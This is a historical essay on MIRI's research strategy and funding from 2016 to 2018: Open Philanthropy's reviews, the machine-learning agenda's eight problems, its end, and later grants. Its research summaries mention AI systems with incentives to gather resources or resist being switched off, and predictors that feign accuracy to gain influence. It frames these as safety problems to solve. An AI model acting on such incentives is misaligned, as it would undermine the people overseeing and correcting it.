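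He wrote this defense of the mathematics in September 2016, after MIRI had announced the machine-learning agenda. If he had been trying to win over Open Philanthropy by moving toward its advisers' interests, this would have been a good time to say that MIRI was doing so.

### Dewey's essay of 2017

Both sides promised to explain their views in more detail. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced that Taylor had written up the main reasons for highly reliable agent design, and Dewey published an essay on the subject by July.

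In Dewey's reconstruction, MIRI argued that designers should first develop a satisfying account of how a highly capable AI system should reason. Without one, they would make many mistakes, and even a small mistake could be catastrophic because people might be unable to intervene once the system became capable enough. Dewey agreed that some mistakes could be catastrophic and that existing theories were unsatisfying, but he doubted that MIRI's mathematics would describe the first advanced systems. As far as he knew, AIXI, a well-known mathematical model of an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power, had not helped anyone design or repair a real system. He also thought that more AI researchers would have supported MIRI's mathematics if it were very promising.

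Dewey saw more promise in training a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, an approach drawn largely from Christiano's writing. He estimated that MIRI's approach, if it matured, would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers to build safe systems, assuming they did little other safety work. Allowing for other safety research, he lowered this to about 10%.

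In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017), Dewey thought 10% was still enough to justify some funding, because other funders and researchers were likely to neglect the work and because he gave weight to the contrary opinion of MIRI's staff, whom he respected. But he considered MIRI about the right size to keep testing the idea and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. As in 2016, doubts about the research limited how much a funder was willing to give for expansion.

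Soares replied that this was a decent summary of MIRI's case, but he revised its claim about mistakes. He worried about early design choices that seem small but later make a system extremely hard to align with what its operators want. He compared them to a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security problems. He expected that a serious flaw would usually produce a system that did not work or was obviously unsafe, rather than a catastrophe. He also thought AIXI was a poor test of whether theory helps, because it mostly combined ideas researchers were already using. He considered probability theory and the work of Claude Shannon and Alan Turing better examples.

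His reply was about the research and did not dispute Dewey's view of MIRI's size. In the same discussion Christiano, the most sympathetic of the 2016 advisers, suggested giving problems that his approach and MIRI's shared, such as making learned predictions reliable, priority over MIRI's work on logical uncertainty and decision theory.

### Whether donors withheld money to change MIRI's research

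At the end of 2016, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt decided to donate to MIRI for the first time. He rejected the argument that donors should use the review as leverage by refusing to give until MIRI changed its research, partly because he thought MIRI was already moving in a direction he liked, with more emphasis on explaining its work. He also thought withholding money was an uncooperative way to influence an organization, and preferred to give and tell MIRI his concerns.

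Cotton-Barratt did not fully endorse MIRI's research, but he supported it because others were now building an academic field around machine-learning safety, and they needed people more than money. MIRI had just missed a fundraising target, so he expected an extra donation to make more difference there. This reasoning conflicted with the funder's preference, because his case for paying MIRI to do something else grew stronger as machine-learning safety became more popular.

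Cotton-Barratt also called the comparison with a graduate student "bemusingly unfair", because he thought much of MIRI's contribution lay in finding ways to state the problems. Steinhardt replied that the reviewers cared about this too, and quoted passages in which they asked whether MIRI's definitions were useful. Cotton-Barratt then accepted that the reviewers had paid significant attention to it.

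Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, argued in the same discussion that young fields progress faster when researchers have secure funding and don't have to please evaluators. She thought researchers should try to explain the work they were already doing, but saw a danger in choosing questions because their answers would be easy to explain. Muehlhauser, who by then worked at Open Philanthropy but had no part in its grant to MIRI, said he had donated to MIRI that year for reasons much like Cotton-Barratt's.

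In another discussion that autumn, a critic of MIRI guessed that some donors had taken Open Philanthropy's mixed verdict as a reason not to pay for further growth. Those donors would have been judging how much funding MIRI deserved, and may not have wanted it to switch to machine learning. There is little sign that anyone withheld money to encourage that switch, although donors who gave nothing had less reason to explain themselves in public.

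## Where the 2016 machine-learning agenda came from

On 4 May 2016 Jessica Taylor announced that MIRI would start working on machine learning. In its mathematical research, MIRI took no position on when people would build general AI or how it would work. Taylor and her colleagues now asked the narrower question of what would follow if techniques similar to the machine learning of the time produced it. They thought recent progress in deep learning suggested that fairly simple methods could be very powerful and general. MIRI put half of its team on the question. Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch were to spend most of their time on it for at least the next year.

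MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the written version of a talk Taylor gave that year, lists her working assumptions. She assumed that advanced systems would probably still rely on something like deep learning, that they would probably arrive within a couple of decades, and that people should build them to carry out particular tasks, such as curing cancer, rather than something as abstract as "learn human values and do what people would approve of." Taylor hoped that systems limited to tasks could still prevent a global catastrophe, which would give people more time to build ambitious systems safely. She was not confident that all these assumptions were true, but she thought they were plausible enough to deserve about as much attention from AI researchers as the most likely alternatives.

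### The eight problems

On 27 July Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues published the full plan, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. It sets out eight problems:

| Problem | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | How can a system detect that its training examples do not settle how to classify a new case? |
| Robust human imitation | How can a system learn to do a difficult task the way a trusted person would? |
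| Informed oversight | How can a system that writes a story also help its human judge to spot plagiarism? |
| Generalizable environmental goals | How can a system aim for a real sandwich in the room, and not just a camera image of one? |
| Conservative concepts | How can a system make new examples of a thing without making bizarre ones? |
| Impact measures | How can a system build a house without stripping the neighbors' houses for materials? |
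| Mild optimization | How can a system stop once it has done a job well enough? |
| Averting instrumental incentives | How can a system have no incentive to gather resources or resist being switched off? |

The first three problems concern ways to keep people closely involved in a system's decisions, and the other five concern systems that act with little supervision.

MIRI's example for the first problem is a program that looks for tanks in photographs. Suppose all its training photos of tanks show cloudy days and all its photos without tanks show sunny days. The rules "there is a tank" and "it is cloudy" both fit these photos perfectly, but they give different answers for a photo of a tank in sunshine. A typical program would settle on one rule, perhaps brightness because it is simpler, and give a confident answer. MIRI wanted a program that would flag the photo as ambiguous and ask a person.

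A method called KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning already does this in simple cases. The program keeps every rule that fits the examples so far. It classifies a new photo only if all the remaining rules agree, and otherwise asks for the correct label and discards the rules that got it wrong. If there are *N* candidate rules, each gives a definite answer, and one of them is always right, the program never makes a mistake. It also asks at most *N* − 1 questions, because each question eliminates at least one wrong rule. With the two rules above, one labeled photo of a tank in sunshine is enough to eliminate the wrong one.

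Researchers had efficient versions of KWIK only for simple sets of rules, not for neural networks. The guarantee also fails if the right rule is not among the candidates, which is likely in a complicated world. Taylor was therefore studying a weaker requirement. Let *Q*(*f*) be the probability that a system initially gives to a rule *f*, and *P*(*f*) the probability it ought to give. She assumed that for some number *k*, every rule satisfies

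*Q*(*f*) ≥ *P*(*f*) / *k*.

If *k* is 10, the system must give a probability of at least 2% to a rule that should get 20%. It can be badly wrong about which rules are likely, but it must still give some weight to any likely rule. MIRI reported early results suggesting that a system could do fairly well on this basis in some settings while avoiding catastrophic errors.

The burrito example illustrates conservative concepts. A system receives detailed information about 100 burritos that people have made and has to make more. If its concept of a burrito is very broad, a system trying to minimize cost may make burritos too small to be a meal, since tiny ones are cheaper and still count. A very narrow concept covers only the original 100, and since the system cannot copy any of them perfectly, it can't make anything. MIRI wanted a concept between these extremes.

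A program trained to recognize burritos and then set to make whatever it rates most confidently as a burrito might make something else, because image classifiers can be confidently wrong about unusual inputs. Taylor described a case in which researchers made a tiny change to a picture of a panda, and a classifier that had labeled it correctly with 57% confidence then labeled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Taylor and colleagues suggested using ambiguity detection here too, so that the system would make only things that are unambiguously burritos. They were not sure that there is a single well-defined kind of "conservative" concept.

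MIRI's *New paper*, the post announcing the full plan, used a cooking robot to explain how ambiguity detection differs from conservative concepts. If the robot finds the fridge nearly empty and considers cooking the cat, ambiguity detection would make it ask whether cats are food, while a conservative concept of food would make it assume they are not.

### The order of events

Open Philanthropy's review could have influenced this plan only if the review, or at least the prospect of a grant, came first. Open Philanthropy did not say when its review began, but two of the papers it reviewed are from April 2016. Soares later said that MIRI had few papers to choose from because it had published only ten relevant ones between January 2015 and March 2016. MIRI therefore probably chose the papers around March or April, although Open Philanthropy may have asked for them earlier.

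| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| During 2015 | MIRI hires LaVictoire, Taylor, Critch and Garrabrant |
| By about May 2015 | Dario Amodei is advising Open Philanthropy |
| September 2015 to April 2016 | Paul Christiano publishes six essays that the agenda paper later cites |
| About March or April 2016 | Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's papers begins (estimate) |
| 4 May 2016 | MIRI announces the machine-learning agenda |
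| June 2016 | The funder's four advisers publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with two others |
| 27 July 2016 | MIRI publishes the agenda paper |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy awards the grant |
| 6 September 2016 | MIRI announces the grant |
| 12 October 2016 | Soares explains the new agenda in a public question-and-answer session |

The award date comes from Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016). Good Ventures is the foundation that ran Open Philanthropy jointly with GiveWell.

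Given these dates, MIRI was probably drafting the agenda while Open Philanthropy was setting up its review. If MIRI took up machine learning because of the review, it must have chosen the problems and committed half of its team within a few months.

But MIRI could learn what the advisers thought without a formal review. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt had criticized its strategy to its staff in 2013. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, Amodei was already a technical adviser when he helped assess applications for the safety research grants that Elon Musk funded in 2015. Christiano had worked with MIRI since 2012, and in 2015 he wrote a paper on game theory with Taylor and Benya Fallenstein. Any influence the advisers had could have built up gradually, without a clear starting date.

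### Evidence that the funder's skepticism influenced MIRI

In the May announcement, Taylor thanked all four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. She credited one of them, Christiano, along with Yudkowsky, with seeding many of the initial ideas, and thanked the other three, Chris Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt, for "valuable discussion". In the July paper, Taylor and colleagues wrote that Amodei and Olah had also seeded ideas, to a lesser extent than Christiano, and that Christiano had strongly influenced two of the eight problems, informed oversight and robust human imitation. His essay on informed oversight had come out about a month before MIRI announced the agenda.

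So the funder's advisers supplied part of the agenda's content. This is good evidence that the advisers influenced MIRI, but not good evidence that money was the reason.

The agenda also addressed one of the advisers' main objections, that MIRI's mathematics was especially unlikely to help if deep learning transformed the world soon. Taylor's first two assumptions match that scenario almost exactly. Someone who wanted to answer the advisers without giving up the mathematics might well have proposed a second program for that scenario.

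MIRI had a financial reason to adopt the machine-learning agenda. The largest grant that Open Philanthropy was considering would have covered about three-quarters of MIRI's budget, and Open Philanthropy was known to prefer machine learning. It made a grant about three months after MIRI announced the agenda, partly in the hope that the agenda would improve MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy's staff said they might rate work under the new agenda more highly than MIRI's mathematical work.

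MIRI came closest to acknowledging this influence when it announced the grant, writing that "challenging and deep conversations" with staff at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy about its strategy had helped it refine its views and arguments. But those conversations had taken place over several years, and MIRI did not connect them to machine learning or money.

MIRI also wanted to appeal to the wider field that Open Philanthropy had criticized it for neglecting. In its May announcement, MIRI said that the new problems had more obvious connections to mainstream AI than its recent work and would make it easier to collaborate with other researchers. In its strategy update that August, MIRI (2016) called the potential to draw machine-learning researchers into safety work "one of several reasons" for the agenda. Such collaboration would help MIRI get more safety research done, whoever paid for it.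 It would also make MIRI more attractive to a funder worried about its isolation, so this reason fits either explanation.

### Evidence that MIRI's staff chose it themselves

Soares gave a different account in October 2016. When a questioner said that MIRI's strategy had changed dramatically, he replied that it had not, and that the new agenda was a natural result of hiring researchers with their own perspectives. He, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein had drafted the 2014 agenda when they were MIRI's only full-time researchers. Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch then joined and wrote up their own view of the problem. Soares said the new plan reflected some changes of mind that everyone at MIRI had made in response to evidence, some older problems that the first agenda had not included, and some real differences in intuition.

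Soares was running a fundraiser at the time and had not been asked about Open Philanthropy, so it is not surprising that he didn't mention the funder. But earlier work supports much of what he said. In 2015 Taylor had proposed "quantilization", a form of mild optimization. A system that uses it picks at random from, say, the top 1% of its possible actions, ranked by their chance of success, instead of always taking the top one. This makes it less likely to choose an extreme plan with harmful side effects that nobody foresaw. Taylor was therefore working on one of the eight problems before Open Philanthropy began its review. MIRI's 2014 agenda already included ambiguity identification, as well as corrigibility, which became part of the eighth problem.

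His account leaves out Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the July paper and whom Taylor had credited with seeding many of the ideas, so the new researchers were not the agenda's only source. But Yudkowsky's involvement doesn't suggest pressure from the funder either, since he had defended MIRI's approach against Karnofsky and his colleagues for years.

Taylor gave her own reasons in the same session. She said that the problems her group worked on most were still neglected, and that work aimed at general AI arriving soon was especially scarce because there would be less safety research overall in that case. She also found machine-learning systems easier to think about because they were concrete, and said she would have had "quite a lot of difficulty" thinking about AI safety without considering how to train systems with feedback. Her remarks came after the grant, but they fit the May announcement, which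 had already cited progress in deep learning. The July paper listed some of that progress, including programs that captioned images, played Atari games and beat a champion at Go. Many people outside MIRI were changing their minds about machine learning for the same reasons, whether or not they hoped for a grant.

The content of the agenda is also hard to explain as an attempt to please Open Philanthropy. The funder preferred research tied closely to current machine learning, but Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees strong enough to cover systems far more capable than any that existed, such as a guarantee that after a certain point a system makes "zero significant mistakes". They proposed some experiments, for example with games containing glitches that a clever program could exploit, but they emphasized theory. The advisers' paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", covers some of the same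 problems in a more practical way. According to MIRI, "Concrete Problems" started with long-term problems that researchers could connect to present-day systems, while MIRI's agenda was less concerned with such systems. If MIRI had designed the agenda mainly to win over these advisers, it would probably have planned more experiments.

MIRI also sent only agent foundations work for review. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because MIRI had done almost nothing on the new agenda by then. But Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, and MIRI could have proposed Taylor's 2015 work on quantilization as a sample of the research to come. Instead, it sent the results it thought most important, which were in mathematics.

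The new agenda was a risky way to seek a large grant from Open Philanthropy, which doubted that MIRI would do well in machine learning. MIRI may still have hoped that the agenda would help, and it may not have known of the doubt in May, since Open Philanthropy did not publish it until September.

MIRI also had money for growth from outside Open Philanthropy. By early August the entrepreneur and computational biologist Blake Borgeson had given it $300,000, the second-largest donation in its history. MIRI said the gift had already let it carry out its growth plans with more speed and confidence. It did not say when the gift arrived, so it may not have known about the money when it planned the agenda.

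### Persuasion or financial pressure

The two explanations are hard to separate because the people who argued for machine learning also advised Open Philanthropy. When Amodei told MIRI's staff that they were neglecting deep learning, the staff may have found his argument convincing, worried about what he would tell Open Philanthropy, or both. In any of these cases, MIRI would have moved toward machine learning and thanked him for the discussion.

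Of the advisers, Christiano had the most visible influence on the agenda and was the least likely to have needed a link to funding to exert it. He and Taylor had already worked together, so his essays on oversight and imitation would probably have interested Taylor even if he had not advised a funder. Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt had worked less with MIRI, so their connection to a possible grant may have mattered more.

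The prospect of a grant could also have helped the advisers persuade MIRI without MIRI deliberately trying to please anyone. MIRI's senior staff would probably have spent less time explaining their work to these critics if no grant had been possible. In that case, the prospect of money would have given the advisers more time to make their case, and their arguments would have persuaded the staff.

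The economist Kyle Myers has estimated how much money it takes to move scientists to new topics. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) on grants for particular subjects. As he explained in LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), he compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their publications were closer to the subject of the grant. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the abstract of an earlier version, in which Myers estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which he called a small difference, took four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year. By this measure, Open Philanthropy's grant, only about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget,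 was far too small to explain why MIRI put three researchers on the new agenda. But Myers studied health scientists applying for grants on a set subject, while Open Philanthropy gave general support. Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch had been at MIRI for about a year at most and had less work there to abandon, and MIRI could hope for larger grants later. The study is a reason to doubt that funders can redirect established researchers cheaply, but it is weak evidence about what a small nonprofit will do with new ones.

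The people at MIRI who did not switch provide better evidence. The advisers objected to MIRI's work on logical uncertainty at least as much as they urged it toward machine learning, and the whole team faced the same funder. Yet Garrabrant, also hired in 2015, and Fallenstein both stayed with the mathematics. In August MIRI listed five people who would work on machine learning and six who would work on logical uncertainty and related theory. Abram Demski and Mihály Bárász, who had agreed to join as full-time researchers, were also due to work mainly on agent foundations. The researchers who moved had their own interest in the new problems, which fits Soares's explanation. The split is also consistent with financial pressure, because an organization might divide its effort in half to satisfy a skeptical funder without giving up its main research.

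Later events also count somewhat against financial pressure as the reason MIRI took up the agenda. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) describes a renewal of $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's researchers left the machine-learning agenda during the same year. If MIRI had taken up the agenda mainly to keep the funder's support, letting it lapse so soon would have been risky. But by 2017 MIRI had logical induction to show for its mathematics, so it may have felt less need to please Open Philanthropy than in early 2016.

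Most likely, Taylor and her colleagues wanted to do this work, and the funder's advisers, especially Christiano, helped persuade them and suggested some of the problems. The funder's skepticism probably influenced MIRI through these advisers, since MIRI was responding partly to their arguments. The prospect of a grant may also have made MIRI more willing to commit half of its team so quickly, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

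Dated drafts of the agenda and a record of when MIRI and Open Philanthropy first discussed a grant would help settle the question. Financial pressure would be a poor explanation if, before anyone mentioned a grant, Taylor had already outlined most of the eight problems and Soares had agreed to staff them. Money would look more important if MIRI had planned a small project and enlarged it after the grant talks began, even if the ideas were Taylor's own. Soares said in September 2016 that he had notes from his conversations during the review and planned to turn them into a series of blog posts. Those notes might show whether the advisers discussed machine learning with MIRI only as a research question or also as a way to win more support.

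## Late 2016 to 2017: a shortfall, shorter timelines and the end of the machine-learning agenda

On 16 September 2016, ten days after announcing Open Philanthropy's first grant, MIRI opened its only fundraiser of the year. It had about 14 months of runway and expected to spend $2 million to $2.2 million in 2017. In its appeal, MIRI (2016) described three levels of funding:

| Target | What MIRI could do |
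|---|---|
| $750,000 | Carry out its growth plans, with some caution |
| $1 million | Take more chances on hiring, at some risk of falling below a year of runway |
| $1.25 million | Grow faster than it expected to, without that risk |

At the two higher levels, MIRI would also be more confident about paying outside researchers to work on logical induction and the machine-learning agenda. It planned to split its own research time about evenly between its two agendas, regardless of how much donors gave.

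By the 31 October deadline, donors had given about $589,000, nearly half of it in the last week. This was about $160,000 short of MIRI's lowest target.

### What MIRI expected a shortage to change

In its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), published eleven days after the deadline, MIRI guessed that donors were waiting until the end of the year and that support was not falling, but its data supported this only weakly. The $1.73 million it had raised so far that year, including $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, would not cover its spending for 2016.

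MIRI expected a lasting shortfall to affect hiring first. It gave promising researchers a three-month trial, and it had more candidates than it could afford to try. Each additional $75,000 a year would probably let it try one more person over the next 18 months, up to a total of three to five. If the shortfall persisted, MIRI would hire much more slowly and build up larger reserves before adding many people. Its senior staff would also spend more time raising money, and its outreach and recruitment projects would be less ambitious. It did not suggest that it would drop a research problem or favor one agenda over the other.

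Donors closed the gap by 22 December. MIRI took in $2.29 million in 2016, nearly a quarter of it (about $560,000) in the last seven weeks, so donors had apparently been waiting after all.

The shortage was too brief to show what MIRI would have cut. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, had explained during the fundraiser that the next two researchers to join would work mainly on agent foundations, and that he hoped the couple after them would work on machine learning. Slower hiring would therefore have mostly hurt the machine-learning agenda, which had only three researchers. Even after closing the gap, MIRI said that money limited how many people it could try out. The lack of money may have left the machine-learning team so small that one or two departures could end its work.

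### Shorter timelines

In April 2017 MIRI announced that its senior staff now expected general AI sooner than before. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* gives some of the evidence. AI research was attracting more money and excitement, which would probably draw in more talented people. DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory had made general AI their stated goal, and such research groups were showing clearer signs of profitability.

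MIRI also cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which within a few months had gone from being unable to beat the weakest human professionals to dominating the strongest. MIRI was struck by how few obstacles researchers had met in scaling up existing techniques, without what it considered a large conceptual advance, and it lowered its estimate of how many breakthroughs AI still needed to rival people in other areas. The other items on the list concerned how many people would try to build general AI, and only this one bore directly on how hard it would be to build.

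MIRI's researchers disagreed about when general AI would arrive, but on average they gave "moderately higher" odds of it arriving before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. Collectively, they still assigned a medium-to-high probability to it not arriving by then.

MIRI concluded that if there was less time, fewer important new groups would appear, so its relationships with existing ones mattered more. It planned to exchange views with OpenAI and DeepMind, other safety researchers, and funders, "especially the Open Philanthropy Project". MIRI also changed its research priorities, because it thought some lines of work would now take too long to produce useful results, and that general AI was more likely to resemble the machine learning of the time if it came soon.

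Jessica Taylor had designed the machine-learning agenda for that case, so shorter timelines should have made it more attractive. Instead, MIRI planned to spend the year on new exploratory directions, which it would mostly keep private, and began hiring software engineers to test safety ideas related to machine learning. MIRI was still interested in machine learning, but it no longer expected much from the eight problems it had chosen the year before.

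### Taylor's essay on short forecasts

A forecast that general AI is near can also help an organization raise money. Taylor made this argument in 2019, two years after she left MIRI, in her essay "The AI Timelines Scam". Anyone seeking a large sum for an AI project has to claim that the project is worth the money, and it looks more valuable if general AI is possible soon. Her example was Japan's Fifth Generation project, a large government program of the 1980s that fell far short of its goals. Some American computer scientists later said in private that colleagues had exaggerated the Japanese threat to get research money from the US government.

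Taylor also thought researchers dismissed skeptics for their manner, or for having no alternative to offer, instead of answering them. She thought secrecy made the problem worse, because outsiders could not check a forecast if the forecaster claimed that explaining it would speed up AI. Her essay opened with an unnamed AI organization that made this claim. She thought people were mostly deceiving themselves rather than lying, and she allowed that general AI might still arrive within 20 years.

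Many readers disagreed. The blogger Scott Alexander objected to calling honest but biased reasoning a "scam". He also pointed out that most people he knew who expected general AI soon worked at nonprofits, whereas Taylor's examples were mostly about companies and professors. Another commenter answered that nonprofits have even more to gain than companies from calling a new technology extremely dangerous, because nonprofits sell advice. Others argued that academic AI researchers were under pressure not to predict general AI soon. Senior researchers such as Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton had said publicly that it was far off, and many in the field feared that a collapse in expectations would cost them their funding.

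A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, argued that it can be rational to plan for general AI arriving early without thinking that the most likely outcome. The reasoning, given in a paper by Owen Cotton-Barratt, is that if general AI comes soon, people will have done less safety work by then, so each additional piece of work makes more difference. An organization that plans this way may appear to expect general AI sooner than it does.

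Taylor's argument gives some reason to be wary of MIRI's 2017 revision, since MIRI relied on donations from people who worried about AI. MIRI mentioned its changed strategic view in that December's appeal, *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*, so the forecast did reach donors. But the revision was small and heavily qualified, and MIRI had given some of its reasons in public. MIRI also told longtime supporters in the appeal that this might be a better year than usual to consider giving to other projects. An organization that had shortened its forecast to raise money would probably not have added that advice.

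AI progress since 2019 has also matched the short forecasts better than Taylor expected, as several later readers of the essay remarked. This doesn't refute her, because a forecast can be both profitable and correct. But it reduces the need to explain the beliefs of MIRI's staff by bias.

### How the machine-learning agenda ended

The agenda's three researchers, Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, had planned to work mainly on it until at least May 2017. On 28 February 2017 MIRI still presented the eight problems as current work. Three weeks later, on 21 March, Nate Soares recorded how much public progress he expected in each area of research by the end of the year. MIRI scored progress from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), based on the largest single result in each area:

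| Area | 2015: predicted, actual | 2016: predicted, actual | 2017: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and related theory | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Trust between a system and its successor | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |

MIRI placed most work on the machine-learning agenda under error tolerance and value specification. These were the only two areas that fell short of the prediction in 2016, and Soares expected both to get the lowest possible score in 2017. MIRI assigned the scores itself, and the agenda was less than eight months old at the end of 2016. The predictions combined how hard each area was with how many hours MIRI would put into it, so a low prediction may partly mean that MIRI already planned to do less.

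By April Taylor was instead working with Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat on a problem with Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far. Some of those programs might contain reasoning systems with goals of their own, which could predict accurately for a while to gain influence over whoever relied on them. MIRI considered this a new priority, most closely related to its older mathematical agenda.

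MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced that Taylor and LaVictoire had left. It gave no reasons and did not mention Critch. MIRI did not completely abandon the agenda's eight problems. It held a workshop on the agenda that year, and in December it listed most of the problems under "robust delegation", a new heading for questions about handing a task to another system that one can trust. At the end of 2018, in its review of the previous year, MIRI wrote that it still thought the problems highly important and returned to them regularly, but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other research.

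Taylor also wrote about the change in a personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*. She said she was not speaking for MIRI or the others involved. She traced the agenda to around March 2016, when she came to think that safety researchers should spend more time on machine-learning systems.

Open Philanthropy's review probably began around the same time or slightly later. Her statement therefore supports the view that the agenda came from her own judgment about research, although the funder's advisers could have influenced her before the review.

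### Departures or a decision

The agenda may have ended because MIRI lost the people working on it, not because MIRI decided to end it. MIRI wrote in July that its priorities had "shifted somewhat", reflecting the loss of Taylor and LaVictoire and the arrival of four new full-time researchers. In 2016, Soares had said the agenda came from new researchers with their own perspectives. If he was right, it is not surprising that the agenda faded when two of the three left.

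The departures also reduced MIRI's spending. In April it had expected to spend about $2.25 million in 2017, but by December it had lowered its estimate to $1.9 million because of turnover among its researchers. It eventually spent just under $2.1 million. MIRI wrote that the largest difference from the plan came from the machine-learning researchers "moving on (on good terms) to other projects." MIRI had budgeted for more research staff than it ended up with, so a lack of money in 2017 did not end the agenda.

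But the agenda was already in decline before any departure became public. In March Soares had predicted little progress, and by April Taylor had turned to the induction problem. MIRI also had the means to rebuild the team, since by July it had received a $1.01 million gift from an Ethereum investor and was hiring. The year before, Bourgon had hoped to add people to the machine-learning side, but MIRI instead put its new effort into agent foundations and the 2017 research program.

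The departures probably ended an agenda that MIRI and Taylor had both begun to doubt. MIRI's remark about tractability is consistent with the scores Soares gave in March 2017, so there is less reason to discount it for coming more than a year later. Even if the departures came first, MIRI still had to decide whether to replace the people who left.

### The grant of October 2017

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years for general support, by far the largest contribution MIRI had received. This came to $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the 2016 grant. The annual amount was close to the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had considered and rejected in 2016.

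The grant covered half of MIRI's conservative estimate of what it could usefully spend from 2018 to 2020. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the increase depended on whether MIRI could raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoids paying more than half of an organization's budget, partly to keep the organization independent. It was open to giving more if MIRI could put more money to good use and found other donors to match it.

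Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for increasing its support sooner than it had expected. It had since made several other grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. More importantly, it had received a very positive review of logical induction from a researcher who was interested in AI safety and, it said, generally regarded as outstanding in machine learning. In 2016 it had found nobody with similar qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

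Logical induction treats probabilities as market prices. These prices have to reflect patterns among mathematical truths, because otherwise a trader who noticed a pattern could profit from it. The algorithm can therefore often give sensible probabilities to claims long before anyone can prove them.

After the review, the advisers' opinions as a whole still left Open Philanthropy skeptical of the value of MIRI's research. It had only become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, given how different it was from other work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy would not normally have made such a grant to a laboratory based on one review, but it also valued MIRI's history and the thought its staff had given to these questions.

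In 2016 Open Philanthropy had mentioned impressive results from the machine-learning agenda as one possible reason for further support. When it increased its funding a year later, the agenda was not among its main reasons. MIRI had by then let the agenda lapse, and the larger grant rewarded the older line of research, which Open Philanthropy's advisers had criticized.

That would have been strange if MIRI had been pursuing the agenda to please its largest institutional funder. MIRI was spending less than planned, so it could have afforded to keep a few people on the problems until the money was secure.

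The argument would be weaker if MIRI already knew in the spring of 2017 about the favorable review, which might have made it confident of a renewal. But by March 2017 the work was producing less than MIRI had hoped, which gave it a reason to move on that had nothing to do with Open Philanthropy.

The grant left MIRI free to choose its next research questions, though MIRI would now depend on Open Philanthropy for about half its planned budget. MIRI expected to spend most of the grant on salaries for researchers, support staff and research engineers. Open Philanthropy had increased its support largely because of a result in pure mathematics, but part of the grant would pay for the programmers MIRI wanted for its new research.

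## 2017 and 2018: new money and the unpublished research program

MIRI wanted those programmers for projects that it began in earnest in 2017 but said little about until late 2018. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Soares (2018) and other staff described the themes of the work, explained why they would not publish its details, and commented briefly on money.

### What MIRI was trying to build

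The projects came from separate ideas of Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. The most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the basic method behind modern machine learning. Gradient descent typically starts with a network with random settings and repeatedly makes small changes to them that reduce the network's errors. The method works on a very wide range of problems, but nobody designs the finished system in detail, and even its makers have trouble explaining how it works. MIRI hoped to find an equally general method that would produce systems people could understand and direct from the start. It was not trying to beat gradient descent on speed or convenience.

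Soares explained his distrust of gradient descent by comparing it to evolution. Natural selection favored genes that spread, yet it produced people who eat ice cream and use birth control, because people want things that used to go along with having more descendants. He feared that a system trained hard to achieve one goal could likewise end up pursuing another.

MIRI also wanted to find parts of thinking that people could follow as thinking. Soares did not want to return to the explicit rules for manipulating symbols that many early AI researchers had written, which are easy to read but cope badly with the real world. He also did not want to ignore the less explicit processing that neural networks do. The third theme was experiments on alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had yet turned into a computer environment. He did not name these problems, but he said one question the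 research might help answer was whether there is a way, without loopholes, to cap how much optimization happens inside an optimizer.

MIRI wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell. Each part of a Haskell program has a type, which specifies what kind of data goes in and what kind comes out, and the compiler rejects a program whose types do not match. In type theory, the mathematics behind this, a type can express a claim, and a program of that type is a proof of the claim. Researchers could therefore check quickly and definitively whether an idea was logically consistent. In November 2018 MIRI hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer who maintained many of the language's libraries.

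MIRI called the purpose of its old and new research "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. As an example, Soares said that at ten he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, and wondered what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned the better concepts that Georg Cantor and later mathematicians had worked out. He judged MIRI's results by how much confusion they removed, and warned that its new methods would not be able to do tasks such as sorting pictures of cats anytime soon.

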